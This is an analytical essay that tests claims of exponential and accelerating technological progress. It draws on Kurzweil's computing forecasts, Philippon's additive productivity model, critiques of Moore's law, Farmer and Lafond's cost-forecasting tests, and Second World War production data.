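A processor's clock speed, the number of basic steps it performs per second, rose exponentially for years and then stalled in 2004. A chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book showed it rising until 2016. He had taken the later part from a 2002 industry projection, and as Muehlhauser and Rieber point out, actual speeds fell far short of it. Transistor counts kept rising exponentially after clock speed stalled, and chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip.

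Progress in memory slowed more gradually. For about twenty years, manufacturers of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, quadrupled the capacity of their chips every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months. From 1998 capacity doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. The amount of DRAM a dollar buys also grew almost perfectly exponentially for many years before slowing. SRAM, a faster and more expensive kind of memory, became cheaper very quickly in the 1980s and more slowly after that.

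The price of hard-drive storage fell exponentially for about thirty years. Then, in October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed several drive factories. Prices rose and stayed comparatively flat for the next few years. Companies that had set their prices assuming storage would keep getting cheaper struggled, and some couldn't offer what they had planned. This interruption contrasts with Kurzweil's frequent claim that his computing curve runs smoothly through wars and depressions.

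The exponential trend in computations per dollar lasted longer. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's series with prices from computer review sites and found that growth was still exponential in about 2014. They considered this the measure that matters to most people, who care about how much computing they can buy rather than how the processor works.

The evidence since then is patchier. Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, tried to check whether hardware was still getting cheaper at its usual rate. The published prices and performance figures seemed to point to a slowdown, but they conflicted, and investigating one discrepancy usually revealed more. Such errors matter much more over short periods. If a source overstates a machine's performance threefold, the error is about one and a half doublings. That hardly matters on a chart covering fifty doublings,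 but it would invalidate an estimate based on three years of data.

Rik Blok, in *Trends in Computing* (2011), tracked the prices of individual computer components from the 1990s until January 2021, and reports a "dramatic slowdown" by the end of that period. Kurzweil's doubling time has also lengthened, though less dramatically, from a year to the sixteen months he gave in 2024. The gap between them may be partly because Blok followed ordinary components, whereas Kurzweil takes the most cost-effective machine of the day, whatever its design. But both report that doubling times have lengthened, and a double exponential predicts that they should shorten.

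Outside computing, progress has been even less consistently exponential. The cost of reading DNA has fallen quickly for a long time, but not at a constant rate. Our World in Data describes a dramatic drop that began in 2008 and brought the price to a dollar for more than 133 million base pairs, the units in which biologists measure DNA. The speed record for a crewed jet has stood since 1976, and Concorde, the supersonic airliner, left service without a successor. Engineers could probably build faster airliners, but airlines have found too few routes and customers to cover the cost. Life expectancy at birth in the United States rose from about 47 years in 1900 to about 77 in 2000, roughly three years per decade, but has risen by only about two years since.

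### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

Kurzweil's 2001 essay also claims that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and that the twentieth century amounted to about 25 years of progress at the pace of its final years. There is no agreed way to measure progress across all of technology, but economists' measure of total factor productivity comes close. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes it as a technology multiplier that makes capital and labour more productive. Economists can't observe it directly, so they calculate it from the part of economic growth that increases in capital and labour don't explain.

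Standard growth theory assumes that total factor productivity grows exponentially. Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that it grows by a constant amount each year. With American productivity set at 1 in 1947, he finds that it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. At first this was growth of 2.45 percent a year. After forty years productivity had nearly doubled, so the same increase amounted to about 1.2 percent, and after sixty years to 1 percent. Economists have long puzzled over why productivity growth slowed. On Philippon's account, the annual increase stayed the same, and the falling percentage is puzzling only if we expect exponential growth.

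Philippon tested this by imagining two forecasters in 1983 who both have the data since 1947. One fits an exponential and the other a straight line. Both curves fit the existing data equally well, so Philippon thinks economists should judge growth models by how well they predict data that wasn't used to fit them. The data after 1983 followed the straight line. If productivity starts at 1 in 1947 and rises by 0.0245 a year, it reaches 1.88 in 1983 and 2.76 in 2019, while an exponential through the same 1947 and 1983 values reaches 3.54 in 2019.

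Philippon repeated the comparison on 129 years of data from 23 countries. In ten-year forecasts, the exponential model's errors were 30 to 60 percent larger than the linear model's. Growth looked linear even in Taiwan, a standard example of a growth miracle.

The yearly increase in productivity has itself risen at a few points in history, however. Philippon finds a single break in the American data, around 1930, which he connects with the spread of electricity. In British data on income per person, he finds two earlier ones, between 1650 and 1700 and around 1830. These rare breaks account for most of the upward curve in the long-run data. His picture resembles the kinked version of Kurzweil's chart, except that his pieces are straight on an ordinary scale instead of a logarithmic one.

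*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) tests the idea more formally. It starts with a strong presumption in favour of the exponential model and updates it with each year's data. By 2022 the probability of the additive model is almost one. The data before 1960 are not enough to choose between the models, partly because neither predicted the break in the 1930s. The test rejects strongly curved growth, but because it compares only two models, it doesn't rule out a gentle curve between them.

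The claim has also become more careful. In 2022 the additive model performed better in all 23 countries, but in the February 2026 version it does so in most of them. In a 2026 abstract for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Jones and colleagues describe American growth as "conditionally additive", meaning that the next increase doesn't depend on how productive the economy already is, but the typical size of the increases may drift over the years.

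If they are even roughly right, Kurzweil's general claim is hard to defend. If the rate of progress had doubled every decade since 1947, the yearly increase in productivity would have been 128 times larger by 2017. Instead it stayed about the same. Kurzweil might object that economic statistics miss much of what technology does for people. He would have a point, since price indexes register improvements in existing products but usually miss the value of wholly new ones. That might hide a good deal of progress, but probably not a 128-fold increase. His narrower claim about computing could still be true, because one sector can improve exponentially while the economy as a whole does not.

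### Choosing the winners

Most of the evidence for exponential progress comes from technologies that people already knew had progressed. Kurzweil described his 49 machines as famous, and a computer generally becomes famous by being better than its rivals. Nagy and colleagues used only records, and a list of records can never go down. Choosing data this way makes sense for measuring the best available machine, but not for describing typical ones. In a chart that Gordon Moore published in 1979, most of the chips Intel had made in the previous two years were ten to a thousand times less complex than his trend line.

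Choosing among technologies causes a similar bias. Researchers are more likely to assemble a century of data on computing than on something that improved for fifteen years and stopped. The top speed of aircraft, for example, would have fit well in a collection of exponential trends in 1965, before it levelled off. A fair test would pick technologies regardless of how they turned out, or make forecasts from early data and check them against later data, as researchers have since done for 53 technologies.

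People can also choose or redefine the measure after seeing the results. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) traces how this happened with Moore's law. In 1965 Moore expected the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component to double every year. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years and began counting components on the most complex chip anyone could make. Other people then extended the law to processor speed, the power of whole computers and finally the price of computing, usually with a doubling time of 18 months. Moore later protested that he had never said 18 months. Mollick (2006) concludes that a law with so many versions is hard to treat as a single prediction.

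Even the early confirmation of Moore's law was doubtful. Moore had predicted 65,000 components on a chip by 1975, and that year he cited a new 16,384-bit memory chip as evidence that the industry was on course. Tuomi found that Moore counted the chip as having about 64,000 components, and that Intel sold it for only a few months. Intel's 8080 processor, which came out in the same period and started the personal computer industry, had 4,500 transistors.

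### Can one curve describe different machines?

Kurzweil's chart puts mechanical calculators and microprocessors on the same line, which he considers its great merit. Unlike transistor counts, calculations per second per dollar can be measured for any machine that calculates. They also reflect improvements that don't depend on smaller transistors, such as starting one instruction before the previous one has finished.

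Tuomi doubts that the machines are comparable. The processor in the first IBM personal computers took about twelve clock cycles to carry out an instruction, and by 2002 processors could carry out three or more per cycle. An instruction can also handle one bit of data or a thousand. Benchmark programs are supposed to solve this by timing computers on realistic tasks, but manufacturers learned to tune their products to the tests. Test designers kept revising the tests and deliberately made the new results incompatible with the old. A computer's speed also depends on its memory, connections and software.

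Even placing a machine on the time axis is hard, because a chip usually stays on the market for about a decade. Tuomi gives the example of a common 16-kilobit memory chip, which could be dated to 1976, when buyers could first get it, or to 1983, when manufacturers were shipping the most. Moving points by several years can make an uneven trend look straight.

Tuomi plotted the number of transistors on every Intel processor and found that it doubled about every 22 months in the 1970s, about every 33 months from the mid-1980s and about every 54 months for most of the 1990s. Counts then rose sharply, mostly because Intel had begun to put memory on the same chip as the processor. The first version of its Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million. Yet if we compare only the 2,250 transistors of 1971 with the 42 million of 2000,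 the average doubling time is almost exactly two years.

During part of this period, Intel's transistors shrank steadily even though its products improved unevenly. *Moore's Law, past and future*, an article on the blog Soft Machines, measures the smallest area a transistor takes up in each generation of manufacturing. By this measure, the number of transistors that fit into a given area doubled every 2.2 years between 1994 and 2002.

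Tuomi also examined prices, which come closest to Kurzweil's measure. Economists use the prices of different computer models to estimate what buyers pay for extra speed or memory, then calculate how the price of a computer of fixed quality has changed. Tuomi used their results to argue against the popular claim that the price of computing halves every 18 months, but he converted the yearly declines into halving times incorrectly. He treated a price that falls by 41 percent a year as if the buyer got 41 percent more for each dollar, which gives a halving time of 24 months. The buyer actually gets about 69 percent more, so the price halves in 16 months.

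| Personal computers in the US | Yearly fall in price | Halving time according to Tuomi | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2000, a different method | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

The first three rows come from one group of economists, and with the correction they support Kurzweil more than Tuomi. The halving time shrinks from one period to the next and falls below 18 months. The last row supports Tuomi, because another economist used a different method for nearly the same years and found prices falling less than half as fast. Estimates for longer periods also differ. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* reports that early studies found yearly declines of 15 to 30 percent and more recent ones 25 to 45 percent. At 15 percent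 a year, the price takes more than four years to halve, and at 45 percent about 14 months.

Kurzweil answered Tuomi by comparing a computer he had used in 1967, as a student at MIT, with one he had recently bought. The first performed 250,000 instructions per second and cost several million dollars, while the second performed a billion per second and cost $2,000. Kurzweil wrote that if Tuomi were right, those computers had never existed, and he accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress in information technology was linear.

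Tuomi hadn't said that. As Muehlhauser and Rieber explain, Tuomi and Kurzweil used the word "exponential" differently. Tuomi meant growth at a constant percentage, and he showed that the percentage varied a lot. Kurzweil meant, more loosely, that computers improve by enormous multiples over a few decades, and he was obviously right about that. If the MIT machine cost $3 million, price-performance had improved about six-millionfold in some 36 years, or one doubling every 19 months on average, before any adjustment for inflation. But comparing two machines gives only the average, so it can't show whether the doubling time was constant, shrinking or growing, which was Tuomi's question.

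The looser meaning is enough for some purposes, such as estimating roughly when $1,000 will buy a certain amount of computation, because irregularities that cancel out over thirty years make little difference. Testing the investment argument requires the stricter meaning, because we can't choose between the argument's two versions using a chart that only shows that computers got much better.

### The choice of unit

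Whether a trend counts as exponential also depends on the quantity plotted. Suppose the cost of a calculation falls by a tenth of its original level every year. The cost follows a straight line to zero after ten years, while the number of calculations per dollar grows hyperbolically and approaches infinity as the ten years end.

Logarithms do the reverse, turning exponential growth into growth by constant amounts. Some familiar units, such as the decibel, are already logarithmic. A sound's level rises by ten decibels each time its power is multiplied by ten, so a sound whose power grows exponentially gains decibels at a constant rate. Philippon mentions 2021 work by Guzey and colleagues that found the same difficulty in research on whether new ideas are becoming harder to find, where the answer depends on which measure of productivity the researcher uses.

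In computing, the unit matters because people don't want calculations for their own sake. Programmers have a saying, known as Wirth's law, that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up. Moore himself complained that many tasks took longer on his new computer with Windows 95 than on a much slower machine with an earlier version of Windows. In 2002, Tuomi thought personal computers had clearly become much more useful over twenty years, but that it was unclear how much more. They had certainly improved less than the number of calculations per dollar would suggest.

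Price-performance is a sensible unit for working out when a computer will match the number of calculations Kurzweil attributes to the brain. Predicting what computers will be able to do also requires knowing how ability depends on computation. If each step in ability takes ten times as many calculations as the last, exponential growth in price-performance produces those steps at a constant rate, one every three or four doublings.

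## How accurate have forecasts based on exponential trends been?

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well past trends forecast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals, beer and milk. For each technology, they picked a past year, forecast later costs using only the data up to that year, and recorded the errors. They repeated this for every possible starting year, forecasting up to twenty years ahead, and made more than 6,000 forecasts in total.

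### Cost as a random walk

Their forecasting method ignores everything about a technology except its past costs. It treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that gets cheaper, and n(t) is a random shock with a typical size of K. For solar modules (the panels without the rest of the installation), μ is −0.10 and K is 0.15. The cost falls by about 10 percent in an average year, but with shocks this large, it should rise in about one year out of four.

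Shocks in this random-walk model are permanent. A technology that gets ahead of its trend keeps its lead and continues from there at the usual rate, whereas an ordinary trend line implies that it will fall back. The forecast therefore starts from the latest cost and applies the average past rate of change.

The forecast gets worse with time for two reasons. Shocks accumulate, and the forecaster has also estimated the drift from a limited number of years, so any mistake in it grows with every year of the forecast. For a forecast τ years ahead that uses m past yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to

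τ + τ²/m

Farmer and Lafond usually based each forecast on five years of data, so that even short histories gave them many forecasts to check. By their formula, the typical error is then about nine times as large for a forecast twenty years ahead as for one a year ahead. With 33 years of data, it is less than six times as large.

The actual errors grew with the horizon in roughly this way, but they were larger than the formula predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by assuming that 63 percent of each shock recurs in the following year. They chose that number because it matched the errors, so the match is partly a result of their choice. Direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 25 percent. Still, one number gave about the right errors at nearly all twenty horizons,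 which would be unlikely if the model were badly wrong.

These results support extending trends, because past rates of improvement were a useful guide to future ones. Forecasts also got better when they used more years of history. The one sign of slowing was that technologies tended to improve a little less than forecast beyond about eleven years, although few of the histories were long enough to test this.

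The selection of technologies makes the results look somewhat better than they should. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and corn. A forecaster working partway through that period could not have known which ones to drop. The test therefore applies to technologies that have already shown sustained improvement, which is unusual. Way, Ives and colleagues (2021) write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies stay roughly constant.

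The method also ignores research budgets, so its success doesn't show whether progress would have continued if budgets had stopped growing.

### A solar forecast and its result

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Using 33 yearly changes, they expected the price to keep falling by about 10 percent a year. Their formula gives these forecasts, in 2013 dollars:

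| Year | Middle forecast | 95 percent band |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

The price was as likely to end up above the middle forecast as below it. The bands are very wide. Even for 2030, after seventeen years of expected decline, Farmer and Lafond gave about a 5 percent chance that modules would cost at least as much as in 2013.

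In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) put the 2023 cost of solar modules at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars. That is about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars, roughly a quarter below the middle forecast. The price had fallen by about 12 percent a year instead of the forecast 10 percent.

The band ran from 7 cents to $1.29, so a price inside it is only weak evidence for the method. The actual price was close to the middle of the band, which is more impressive. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of three and a half. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that the method's forecasts of renewable costs have typically stayed within their 95 percent bands so far. Farmer helped invent the method, but anyone can check the 2013 forecast, which was published long before 2023, against public prices.

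### Trends against experts

Energy planners have more often relied on expert judgement and large economic models, but for solar power both did worse than simple trends. Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 model projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 percent a year, and all were below 6 percent. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year, which adds up to 80 percent over the decade, compared with 23 percent under the average projection. A forecast using the long-run rate of about 10 percent a year would have predicted a fall of 65 percent, which is also too small but much closer.

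The modellers made these errors partly because many of them capped the growth of renewable energy or assumed a minimum cost. Actual costs repeatedly fell below those minimums.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared trend models with experts' estimates of future costs, which the experts gave in interviews with a range for each. Some of the models extended past costs over time, and others related costs to how much of the technology had been installed. The researchers produced forecasts from various past years for six energy technologies and checked them against costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate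 the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, a research centre involved in the work, both the experts and the models were too pessimistic about five of the six.

None of the forecasts looked more than ten years ahead, so this evidence covers only a short period. The technologies are also related, so several of them beating expectations in the same decade would be weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes. The researchers warn against concluding that trend models are better in general.

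Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Overconfidence is a more consistent problem. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that actual values too often fall outside the ranges that experts give. Meng and colleagues likewise found that experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the models produced.

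Experts may be more useful if they assess a technology's characteristics instead of forecasting its progress directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised. Researchers then estimate how fast the technology is likely to improve, based on how similar technologies have developed. When the method's inventors tested it on solar and wind power, its cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent.

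Trend forecasters also have to decide which trend to extend. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power into the turbine and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper each year since 1980, but average costs for the rest have not fallen in almost three decades, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. If both parts cost the same today and turbines halve in price, the total falls by only a quarter, and each further halving saves less. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar power, both parts of the cost have fallen by about 12 percent a year, and they expect the decline to continue. Their floor for wind is based on data, unlike the earlier modellers' floors, which had little evidence behind them, but it still depends on non-turbine costs staying flat.

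### Kurzweil's formula for computing

In 2001 Kurzweil turned his chart of computing into a formula. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a given year is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This double exponential gives 2.5 billion calculations per second for 2000 and about 10¹⁶ for 2023, close to the 2 × 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil attributed to a human brain. The 2023 figure was a forecast made more than twenty years in advance.

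The sixteen-month doubling time and the other figures he gave in 2024 imply that $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second that year. Prices had risen about 80 percent since 2000, so $1,000 in 2000 dollars bought about 9 × 10¹⁴. The table compares the adjusted figure with the formula and with a simpler forecast that starts from the same point in 2001 but holds growth at that year's rate.

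| Calculations per second for $1,000 in 2024 (2000 dollars) | Amount | Compared with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's double exponential | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 25 times too high |
| Exponential at the growth rate of 2001 | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ | 3 times too high |
| Outcome, from Kurzweil's later figures | 9 × 10¹⁴ | |

Computing improved enormously, but the acceleration did not continue. According to the formula, the doubling time should have fallen from fourteen months in 2001 to eleven in 2024, but by Kurzweil's own account it was about sixteen. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) still held that growth was accelerating, describing the trend as "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential growth".

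The formula predicted the actual 2024 level of computing for late 2019, so the 25-fold error amounts to a delay of only a little over four years. The delay keeps growing because the formula's doubling time gets shorter every year. At a steady sixteen months per doubling, $1,000 will buy Kurzweil's estimate of a brain's computing power in about 2030, not 2023.

In recent talks Kurzweil cites a different number, a 75-quadrillion-fold increase in computing per dollar since 1939. That is 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every year and a half, which is close to the 59 or so that the formula implies. Most of those years were already in the data when he fitted the curve, so his 2001 forecast has to be judged on what happened after 2001.

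Prices of ordinary computers suggest a larger shortfall. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a computer as fast as a human brain would cost $4,000, or about $6,000 after inflation. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with a version of Apple's iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000 and could perform 11 trillion calculations per second. The iMac Pro was nearly 2,000 times slower than the computer he predicted, and it cost more. The comparison is unfair because iMac Pro buyers also pay for a screen and a design, while Kurzweil's chart uses the machines that offer the most computing for the money. But if his chart is as straight as he says, even those machines were about a hundred times too slow in 2019.

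### Kurzweil's dated predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists many predictions for 2009 and 2019. Most of them concern what people would do with computers, so their accuracy depends on his judgement as well as his trends.

Kurzweil graded his 147 predictions for 2009 himself, counting 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent, a figure his admirers often repeat. "Essentially correct" meant that a prediction had not come true by the end of 2009 but seemed only a few years away. He considered this category fair because the book had made its predictions by decade.

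He also read his own wording generously. In the book, he had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted phones in shirt pockets and music players pinned to blouses. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he included cameras and MP3 players among the computers. He had also predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye. He counted this as correct because a few such products existed, and pointed out that he had never said they would be common.

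In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked people other than Kurzweil to grade the same book. He divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated in random order on a five-point scale from true to false. One volunteer rated all 172. The volunteers rated the predictions as much less accurate than Kurzweil had. A strict deadline does not explain the difference, because they could mark a statement true if it had come true by 2011. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave even lower ratings, but its results deserve less weight because it worked under looser conditions.

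Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. The last row below shows the results, as reported in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| Predictions for | Graded by | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 11% | 46% |
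| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The volunteers' results are more believable than Kurzweil's, but it is hard to say how good 42 percent is, because nobody graded a rival forecaster's list in the same way and some predictions are much easier than others. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first prediction false and the second true, although the second was almost trivial. Other predictions were specific and far from obvious in 1999, such as the wide use of neural networks by 2019. Armstrong considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

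The predictions for 2019 did worse partly because many of them depended on the same few technologies. Kurzweil expected people to make phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into their eyes, and to touch one another at a distance through convincing artificial sensations. Virtual reality did not become that good or that popular, so the predictions that relied on it failed together. His software forecasts were more accurate. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted that speech recognition and translation apps had arrived roughly as described, though only shortly before 2019, while chips made from carbon nanotubes had not.

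Other predictions failed because people did not want something that was already possible. Kurzweil expected most meetings to take place remotely by 2019. The technology existed, but most people kept meeting in person until the 2020 pandemic forced them to stop. Trends in price-performance are of little help in predicting when people will change their habits.

### From a trend to a date

When a forecaster extends a trend to a threshold, an error in the threshold moves the date by

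delay = T × log₂(error)

where T is the doubling time. If performance doubles every 1.5 years and the task turns out to need ten times as much computing power as expected, the delay is 1.5 × 3.3, or about five years.

| The task needs | Delay if T is 1 year | Delay if T is 1.5 years | Delay if T is 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times more | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 times more | 10 years | 15 years | 30 years |
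| A billion times more | 30 years | 45 years | 90 years |

Kurzweil's own figure for a billionfold error, 24 years, is lower because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking.

Errors in the doubling time shift a forecast much more than errors in the threshold. A thousandfold improvement takes ten years if performance doubles every year and twenty if it doubles every two years, so a twofold error in the doubling time shifts the forecast by ten years, compared with only one or two years for a twofold error in the threshold.

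Random shocks also make dates uncertain, and Farmer and Lafond's formula gives an estimate of how much. In a twenty-year forecast for solar modules, the true price should fall within a factor of three of the middle forecast about two times in three. With prices falling 10 percent a year, a factor of three is almost twelve years of progress. Transistors have larger yearly shocks, so the same band extends a factor of six in each direction. But their price has fallen about 40 percent a year, which makes a factor of six less than four years of progress. Dates for fast-moving technologies can therefore be more reliable even though their prices are harder to predict, which helps explain how Kurzweil's formula could be wrong by a factor of 25 but late by only four years.

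All of this assumes that the task only requires more computing power. Chess fit that assumption, because programs could already search through possible moves and faster hardware let them search further ahead. In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. But if nobody knows how to write the program, or if the task depends on data, experiments or customers, a faster computer may not help. The delay then doesn't depend on the doubling time, so the table doesn't apply. Some researchers avoid part of this problem by extending trends in what AI systems can do, such as the length of the tasks they complete.

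As of December 2026, Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has three years left, so it is too early to judge. It looks far more plausible than it did when he made it. The best AI systems now outperform specialists at many intellectual tasks, though they cannot yet do everything that a capable person can. The way he graded his predictions for 2009 suggests that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether this one came true, unless they agree on a definition of human-level AI beforehand.

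Even if Kurzweil's date proves correct, his reasoning for it will have been partly wrong. He expected that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain several years before the software was ready. Hardware at that price is late, but AI has advanced anyway because companies train and run their systems in data centres that cost billions of dollars. Price-performance, the computing power each dollar buys, does not reflect the size of that spending.

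## Does more money cause faster progress?

Spending and progress have risen together for decades in computing, solar power and many other technologies. In the investment argument, this is a sign that money speeds progress. But progress also attracts money, because people buy more of a product as it gets better and cheaper. The two could also rise together for unrelated reasons, with spending rising because the economy grows and technology improving because science advances.

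Kurzweil's feedback loop makes it harder to tell whether money speeds up progress. If success attracts investment, as he says, a successful technology's budget will grow even if the extra money achieves nothing. To measure the effect of money, researchers need cases in which spending changed for reasons unrelated to how well the technology was doing. Wars and the rules for awarding government research grants provide some of these cases.

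### Why trends can't settle the question

Moore's law and Wright's law make different predictions for an industry that stops growing, but Sahal showed in 1979 why we usually can't tell which one fits past data better.

Suppose that cost, c, falls exponentially at a rate μ, and that cumulative production, Z, grows exponentially at a rate r:

c = c₀e^(−μt)

Z = Z₀e^(rt)

The second equation can be solved for time, which gives t = (1/r) ln(Z/Z₀). Putting this into the first equation gives

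c = c₀(Z/Z₀)^(−μ/r)

This is Wright's law, although production doesn't affect cost in the first two equations. Solar modules are an example. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) analysed 41 years of data in which prices fell by about 12 percent a year and cumulative production grew by about 32 percent a year. The ratio μ/r is 0.38, so each doubling of production should appear to cut the price by 23 percent. The paper also fitted Wright's law directly and got the same exponent.

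Sahal's result matters in practice because production usually grows exponentially. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses cost and production data for 62 technologies, covering between 10 and 39 years each. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured exponents for Wright's law were close to those given by Sahal's formula.

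Nagy and colleagues also compared the two laws as forecasting tools, testing each on past data much as Farmer and Lafond later did. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The difference between the laws was only about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. They also tried a model that included both time and cumulative production. It fitted the past well, but they dropped it from the comparison because it forecast so badly. Its forecasts were poor because the effects of time and production could not be reliably separated in the data.

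The 2017 comparison covered 51 technologies and had a similar result, with Wright's law predicting only slightly better. This is a weak performance, because Lafond and colleagues used each technology's actual future production in the Wright's law forecasts, while the Moore's law forecasts used no future data. Knowing future production barely helped because production seldom departed much from its trend.

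Cumulative production grows especially smoothly, which makes it almost equivalent to a measure of time. It adds up all previous years, so a boom or slump in one year changes the total only a little. In the aluminium data, the growth rate of yearly production typically differed from its average by about 26 percentage points, but the growth rate of cumulative production differed by only 4.

Reverse causation can also make production look powerful when it isn't. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain this with a model by Nordhaus. Let a be the rate at which cost would fall anyway, b the true effect of cumulative production, d the growth in demand from outside causes and ε the elasticity of demand. If everything grows exponentially, someone who fits Wright's law will measure an exponent of

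(a + bd)/(aε + d)

instead of b. Suppose cumulative production has no effect on cost, so b is zero. Cost falls by 10 percent a year on its own, demand grows by 5 percent a year, and each 1 percent fall in price raises purchases by 1 percent. The formula then gives 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67. Each doubling of production appears to cut cost by 37 percent, and all of that is an illusion.

Some real estimates appear to have this problem. The cost of isopropyl alcohol, an industrial solvent, fell by about 4 percent a year over nine years, while its cumulative production grew by about 2 percent a year. Under Wright's law, these figures imply that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 69 percent, but at that pace production would take thirty years to double. Other researchers have found that technologies can improve a good deal before commercial production begins, which also counts against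 production as the main cause of improvement.

Money may still speed up progress, but we can't tell whether it does from a smooth history of falling costs and rising production, no matter how many technologies that history covers.

### The Second World War as an experiment

An industry whose production rises and falls abruptly would be more informative, especially if its customers ignored prices. American arms production in the Second World War nearly fits that description. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and production later levelled off and dropped as the needs of the armed forces changed. In 1943 a War Department review board wrote that in a war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Price was one of the government's criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 speed of delivery and the use of spare capacity had replaced it.

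Ford began making an armoured car in May 1943. Output reached 400 vehicles a month by September and had fallen steeply by the following spring, but the labour hours needed for each vehicle kept falling throughout. So the improvement can't have come from making more cars each month, though it could have come from accumulated experience or the passage of time.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets to separate the effects of experience and time. The first contains monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series, mostly for aircraft made at particular plants, but also for ships and Ford vehicles. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 products from all categories of war materiel. Greenwald found these costs in a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. The third consists of price indexes for contracts placed by branches of the War Department.

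Their main regression relates changes in cost to changes in experience, which here means cumulative production:

change in log cost = −a − b × change in log experience

If experience did all the work, a would be zero, and a month in which a factory made nothing would bring no improvement. If time did all the work, b would be zero, and costs would fall equally fast in busy and idle months. The estimates lie in between:

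| Data | Average fall in cost per month | Fall in cost from each doubling of experience | Share of the decline explained by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs, 523 products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. This supports the investment argument, because the government's orders brought costs down faster than they would otherwise have fallen. It also contradicts the strict form of Wright's law, in which costs fall only as production accumulates.

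The evidence is stronger for some products than for others. For contract prices, neither effect is statistically distinguishable from zero when the regression includes both, and the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend. The main regression also leaves out the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other common goods, whose prices rose. The results for labour hours are much more robust, but some of the labour savings may have come from giving workers more machinery, which also costs money.

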